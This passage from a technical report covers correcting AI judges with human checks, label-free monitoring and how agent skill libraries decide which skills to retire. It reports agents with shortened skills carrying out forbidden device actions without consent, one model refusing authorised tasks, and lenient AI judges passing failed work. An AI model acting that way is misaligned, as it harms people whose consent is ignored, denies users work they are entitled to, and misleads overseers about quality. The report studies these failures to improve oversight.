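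These results don't show that the judges are bad at recognising correct comments. A software director at Beko told the researchers that developers often choose "won't fix" quickly to get a change into production. The judges saw only the change, its title and description, and the comment, so they couldn't know about deadlines or safeguards elsewhere in the code. Trained raters who judged only correctness might agree with these judges much more often.

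A team therefore has to decide what its human verdicts should measure before it uses them to correct a judge, because the correction moves the estimate towards whatever the people were judging. If people reject correct comments because they don't have time to deal with them, the corrected rate will include those rejections.

### When the judge changes

A correction applies only to the version of the judge that the team measured. In the Beko data, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.1 mini would have raised the share of comments judged useful from 69% to 91% for the same comments. The scale also affected GPT-5.2's agreement with developers, which was 45% with the yes/no question and 59% with the 0–4 scale. Karakaya and colleagues advise checking a judge again after every change to its model, prompt or rubric.

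Suppose an update makes the close judge more lenient, so that it rejects 19% of findings instead of 29%, while the true rate stays at 25%. The right correction is now +6 points. A team that still subtracts 4 points would estimate 15% and might conclude that a degraded component had recovered.

GLIDE's monitor avoids this error because it computes a new correction each week from that week's human checks. Only the weight λ comes from earlier weeks, and an outdated weight makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The risk is greater for a team that measures its judge once and then stops checking, or that pools checks from before and after an update.

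Rechecking the judge doesn't always require new human verdicts. A team that has stored its checked outputs can run the new judge on them and compare its scores with the existing verdicts. In GLIDE's example, the team would have 1,000 checked conversations after 50 weeks. But stored outputs can't show how the judge handles a new version of the component, which may make different mistakes. If the component and the judge run on the same underlying model, one update can change both, so the team also needs some verdicts on new outputs.

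### Monitoring with no human labels

Some methods need no current human verdicts. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. Using old labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the cases above it had a small actual error. In production, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

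The guarantee against false alarms requires that false accusations make up no larger a share of all cases in production than in the old data. Nobody can check this assumption without new labels. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on data where they knew the answers, and it held only about half the time, although when it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point. An AI judge could easily break the assumption. If an update made the judge wrongly reject 15% of findings instead of 5%, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the component hadn't changed.

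The method detected 83% of the harmful artificial changes to four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the changes were real differences between states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but it missed about half of the harmful changes in the more realistic test. In the noisy-picture experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a different label-free method never raised an alarm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for disagreement between models.

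A method without labels also can't detect a change in what counts as correct. AutoCommenter, for example, had learned Google's old guideline on Python imports. A judge that had learned the same guideline would have kept accepting comments that were now wrong, and two models that had both learned it would have agreed with each other.

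## Agent skill libraries: deciding what to retire

Bugbot, Cursor's review agent, can also switch off rules it has learned. Zhao describes how it turns downvotes, developers' replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules, then evaluates them against incoming pull requests. A candidate with enough evidence becomes active and starts to influence reviews. Bugbot can disable an active rule that begins to generate "consistent negative signal". More than 110,000 repositories have enabled this learning, which has produced 44,000 rules, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

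The announcement gives no numerical limit. The choice of limit matters because a rule learned in one repository probably collects few verdicts. Suppose "consistent" meant three rejections in a row. A healthy rule with a 10% rejection rate has a one in 1,000 chance of being rejected on its first three verdicts, so a library of 44,000 such rules would lose about 44 that way. But a rule with a 25% rejection rate would last for 84 verdicts on average, or 28 weeks at three verdicts a week.

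A rule can also become unnecessary without getting worse, because a newer model does the right thing without being told. Verdicts on the agent's output can't show this, since the output is good with or without the rule.

### Why libraries need pruning

Learned rules are one kind of agent skill. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes a skill as a reusable procedure, such as a function or a page of instructions. An agent keeps its skills in a library outside the model and retrieves those that seem relevant to each task. Of the 124 papers in the survey, 103 date from 2026, so most of the evidence on managing these libraries is very recent.

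Adding skills helps only up to a point. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), an agent that kept every skill it wrote improved at first, then fell back to roughly its first-round level as the library grew. Defective skills misled the agent directly and served as reference material for new ones. A sound skill can also become defective when a tool or data format it relies on changes, and *SoK* (2026) finds that current systems rarely check for this.

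Judging a skill is harder than judging a checker. People can trace a finding to the checker that reported it, but a skill influences a whole task, often together with several other skills. Even if a developer accepts the result, the skill may have helped, done nothing or hindered the work. To find out which, a team has to compare runs with and without the skill.

### Redundant and ineffective skills

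*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 1,251 publicly available skills. For each skill, a language model wrote a task that stated a goal but left out the knowledge the skill supplies. The main model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task three times with the skill and three times without. Its score was the share of checklist items it passed, counting only items that require the skill's knowledge. Three other models did the same tasks.

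A high score without the skill can just mean the task was easy. The researchers therefore kept a task only if the skill raised at least one other model's score by more than 10 percentage points. This check kept barely half of the tasks on which the main model scored 80% or more unaided, and left 844 skills.

The *gain* from a skill is the score with it minus the score without it. One published rule retires a skill when the gain is within 10 points of zero. Wang and colleagues instead propose retiring a skill when the score without it is at least 80%. The table shows what each rule would remove.

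| State | Score with skill | Score without | Right action | Skills | Removed by gain rule | Removed by unaided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill helps | 70% or more | under 40% | Keep | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant: the model no longer needs it | 70% or more | 70% or more | Retire | 271 | 166 | 209 |
| Ineffective: the model fails either way | under 40% | under 40% | Repair | 73 | 42 | 0 |
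| Everything else | – | – | – | 302 | 27 | 14 |

The gain rule removes 57.5% of the ineffective skills because the gain is zero when both versions fail, just as it is when both succeed. More data makes this worse. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with or without a skill. With ten verdicts on each version, chance differences hide the lack of gain, and the rule retires the skill only 22% of the time. With 100 verdicts on each, it retires the skill about 91% of the time.

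The unaided rule's perfect record is partly true by construction, because an ineffective skill is defined as one with an unaided score under 40% and the rule retires only skills with a score of at least 80%. A fairer test uses one task to decide whether to retire a skill and a second task to determine its state. Wang and colleagues could do this for 124 skills, which gave 29 decisions about skills that were ineffective on the other task. The gain rule retired the skill in 13 of these decisions (45%) and the unaided rule in 4 (14%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 percentage points, so the unaided rule is probably better, but how much better is uncertain.

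The unaided rule's decisions are also more repeatable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Between decisions on the two tasks, kappa was 0.42 for the unaided rule and 0.23 for the gain rule. The gain rule subtracts the scores, which cancels much of what is stable about a skill and leaves mostly noise. Still, 0.42 is modest, so one task isn't enough reason to delete a skill permanently.

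The gain rule works much better if it retires a skill only when the score *with* the skill is also at least 70%. It then retires only 7% of the ineffective skills in the two-task test, and its kappa rises to 0.47. The original rule therefore did poorly because it ignored whether the agent succeeded at all. The new version also keeps 39 redundant skills that the unaided rule would retire, even though they still raise the score by 10 points or more. A team that cares about those gains might prefer it.

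Confusing the two states may do little harm in the short run. Wang and colleagues applied each rule to a separate benchmark, SkillsBench, deleted the skills it selected, and reran the tasks. Neither rule caused a detectable loss, though deleting every skill lowered performance by 19.1 points. This isn't surprising, since removing a skill that doesn't work shouldn't hurt performance. The longer-term harm is that the team wrongly records the ability as one the model has, and nobody repairs the skill.

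### What human verdicts would change

AI judges supplied all of these scores, and Qwen3.6-27B graded its own work. A second judge reached the same retirement decision on 91.4% of 444 unaided runs. This eases the concern that Qwen favoured itself, but it doesn't show that either judge agrees with people. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 checklist items near the threshold and found that 9% of the full marks it could check were unsupported.

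A team relying on sparse human verdicts would have none on unaided runs unless it withheld the skill from some tasks, because users judge what the agent delivers, normally with the skill switched on. To measure the skill's gain, the team would also have to divide its verdicts between runs with and without the skill. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time either way, splitting 20 verdicts equally gives an estimate of the gain with a standard error of 18 percentage points. Using all 20 on unaided runs would estimate the unaided success rate with a standard error of 9 points.

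Telling a redundant skill from an ineffective one takes few verdicts when their unaided success rates are far apart. A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) comparing rates of 40% and 80%, with 5% error rates, would need about eight verdicts on average by Wald's approximation. Five acceptances or three rejections in a row would be enough. The verdicts should cover different tasks. Wang and colleagues found that, with three runs per skill, 11.4% of skills were misclassified when the runs covered three tasks and 16.1% when they repeated one task.

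When both outputs are identical, the skill made no difference, but somebody still has to judge whether the output was right. In a replay that compares two versions, people can skip these cases.

### How much evidence to require

Published systems differ widely in how much evidence they require before removing a skill. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) retires a skill after at least 100 trials if its success rate is 45% or less (successes minus failures, divided by trials, is −0.10 or lower). On difficult programming tasks, the agent's success rate rose by 32.8 points over 100 rounds as it built up its library.

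A harsher version required only 20 trials and retired skills that scored 0 or lower, meaning a success rate of 50% or less. Success then fell by 1.9 points, whereas it rose by 0.2 points when the agent used no skills. Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to unlucky early results. Chance does play a larger part with so few trials. A skill with a true success rate of 55% would fail the harsher test at its first check 41% of the time, but the original test only about 3% of the time.

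But the experiment changed the cut-off as well as the number of trials, and neither version compares a skill with having no skill. The agent passed only about 26% of these tasks unaided, so a skill that raised the rate to 40% would help a lot, yet both versions would eventually retire it. On easy tasks, both would keep a skill that lowered success from 90% to 60%. Waiting for 100 trials protects against bad luck but doesn't fix these errors. The paper's proof that performance can't fall far below the no-skill level wrongly assumes that the score measures improvement over having no skill.

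*SkillMentor* (2026) also counts only runs with the skill, and removes any skill whose success rate falls below 5%. Without a minimum number of uses, such a rule would remove any skill that failed on its first use.

Very little evidence can be enough to retire a skill when a mistake is dangerous. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) retires a skill after two harmful uses. In its tests, none of the 169 skills that reached this limit came back into use, whereas without the rule agents retrieved 144 of 150 such skills again. It also retires a skill if its usefulness is below 0.35 after two observations. This rule is harder to defend because, if usefulness is the share of successes, a skill that works 70% of the time has a 9% chance of failing twice and being retired. The amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm would come from retiring a good skill or keeping a bad one, as in the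 expected-loss calculation for AutoCommenter.

### Protecting new skills and letting old ones return

Using a fixed number of trials assumes that every verdict is equally informative. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead collects evidence about each skill by withholding it at random. The system trains a small model on repeated attempts at the same task and decides separately for each attempt whether to include each relevant skill.

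Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task. It succeeds in three of the four attempts with a particular skill and one of the four without it, so the skill's estimated benefit on that task is 50 percentage points. All eight attempts are at the same task, so an easy task can't make the skill look good. The system includes or omits each of the other skills independently, so a useless skill gets no lasting credit for appearing alongside a useful one. The system averages these differences over many tasks and gives older results less weight.

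The attempts without the skill also show whether the model still needs it. With the system's Beta(1, 1) prior, 9 successes in 10 such attempts give an estimated unaided success rate of 83%.

The system keeps every new skill until it has enough comparisons to judge it. It then removes a skill as harmful only if even an optimistic estimate of its benefit is below zero. It retires a broad planning skill only if the estimated benefit is zero or less and even a cautious estimate of the model's success rate without the skill is above both a fixed minimum and the usual unaided rate for that type of task. The second condition prevents the system from mistaking an ineffective skill for a redundant one. The system retired one skill after the model's unaided success rate on its tasks had reached 97% and the skill's benefit was zero.

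In an experiment on simulated household tasks, a model trained with a library that could drop skills succeeded 72.7% of the time when tested without skills. When the researchers kept every skill in the library throughout training, the model succeeded only 53.1% of the time without them. Keeping every skill may have made the model dependent on them, though this finding applies less to a model that is no longer being trained.

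A retired skill can return if the model starts failing without it, while one removed as harmful can't. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and puts every retired skill's name on a blocklist. Accuracy on spreadsheet tasks was 56.5% with the list and 50.4% without it, so preventing bad skills from returning seems useful. However, the list also keeps out good skills that were retired because of bad luck, and it doesn't stop a bad skill from returning under a new name. Zhu and colleagues avoid the second problem by comparing the content of new skills with that of skills removed as harmful.

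### How a lenient judge stops retirement

All of these systems depend on detecting when the agent has failed. If an AI judge marks failures as successes, bad skills look good and are never retired. Wang and colleagues cite *The Blind Curator* (2026), which found that beyond a certain level of leniency, no amount of data lets the system retire skills based on their results. Random errors in both directions didn't have this effect.

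If a skill always fails, its measured success rate is the share of its failures that the judge passes. The Ratchet rule removes skills with a measured rate of 45% or less, so it cannot remove even a completely useless skill if the judge passes more than 45% of failures. Some judges are this lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* tested how well 14 language models judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

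The same leniency causes other rules to retire too many skills. For example, a judge might pass 75% of failures when evaluating a valuable skill that raises success from 20% to 50%.

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Rate according to the judge | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |

The unaided rate now reaches 80% and the gain is below 10 points, so both rules tested by Wang and colleagues would retire the skill as redundant. Also requiring that the agent succeed with the skill wouldn't prevent this, because the judge's 87.5% success rate meets that condition.

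The damage from a lenient judge may not show in overall results. The agent in *The Blind Curator* writes new skills in response to failures, and quality fell only where the judge's leniency also prevented it from doing so. Judges are most likely to be lenient on hard tasks, because without a reference answer they have to know what a good answer looks like. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to solve the task.

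*The Blind Curator* recommends testing the judge on deliberately defective outputs before relying on it. If the judge passes 15 of 20, the exact 95% interval for the rate at which it passes defective outputs is 51% to 91%, entirely above the 45% threshold. Human verdicts on a random sample of real outputs can then correct the judge's rate, as with GLIDE.

### Safety conditions that tests never reach

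Even accurate verdicts on every test can't justify removing an instruction that the tests never exercised. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, give the example of a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. The skill explains how to operate the camera and requires the consent of everyone who lives there. A newer model may no longer need the operating instructions. But if everyone has consented in every test, removing the consent rule won't change the results either, so the rule will look just as redundant.

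The researchers tested this on 12 skills for controlling devices such as doors, cameras and heaters, mostly in simulation. For each of four models, they deleted an instruction if removing it kept success on authorised tasks within a set margin. This removed over 94% of the instructions and left 31 of the 48 shortened skills empty, but all 48 still passed the tests.

They then repeated each request with one fact changed so that the action was no longer allowed. For instance, in the second version of the camera request, one resident hadn't consented.

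| | Forbidden actions carried out, of 432 trials |
|---|---|
| Full skill | 38 |
| Shortened skill | 265 |
| Shortened skill, with a separate program checking permission | 0 |

A rule based on unaided performance has the same weakness, because the models could do the authorised tasks without the skill. Users' verdicts may not help either, because the person who requested the video will probably accept it and the resident who didn't consent isn't asked for a verdict.

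The separate program is more reliable than an instruction because it blocks a forbidden action whatever the model proposes. However, GPT-5.6-sol completed only 27 of 36 authorised tasks with the shortened skill, down from 34 with the full one, mostly because it refused to act. When the researchers added a prompt explaining who was responsible for checking permission, all four models stayed within the allowed 10-point loss, but one more refusal would have put GPT-5.6-sol over that limit.

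Before retiring a skill, a team should separate its instructions on how to do something from its conditions on whether to do it. Testing a condition means creating cases that violate it, because a random sample of tasks may not contain any. If a condition matters in one task in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 randomly chosen tasks will include no such case.

### Getting evidence about a retired component

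Since a retired component gets no ordinary verdicts, a team can keep running it with its outputs hidden and ask people to judge a sample of them. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* uses a similar precaution for new skills, which are recorded but hidden from the agent until each has been tested alone and in combination with the others.

In the running example, suppose the team retires a healthy checker by mistake but keeps running it, and people judge five of its hidden findings a week. The SPRT needs about 37 verdicts on average to clear a healthy checker, so the team would discover the mistake after about seven weeks. By then developers would have missed about 1,300 true reports. Judging 20 findings a week would reduce that number to about 330. The test should use only new verdicts, because the old ones include the unlucky run that led to the retirement.

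Each test also has a 5% chance of readmitting a degraded checker, so one that hasn't changed will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. A retest should have a reason, such as a repair or a new model.

Running a skill unseen is harder than running a checker unseen, because the agent has to do the whole task a second time. Physical actions may be possible to repeat only in a simulation. The people who judge hidden outputs may also apply different standards from the users who would normally receive them. Readmission on trial avoids that difference because the team restores the skill for a random share of tasks and users judge the results as usual. Comparing those tasks with the rest shows whether the skill helps, and the team can stop the trial if the skill does harm.

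A change of model is a particularly good reason to run such a trial. Wang and colleagues found that 19% to 32% of the skills a rule retired for one model still helped another. They therefore recommend keeping retired skills in the library and deciding separately for each model which skills to retire. Reusing the tasks makes labelling the skills for a new model 61% cheaper than starting again.
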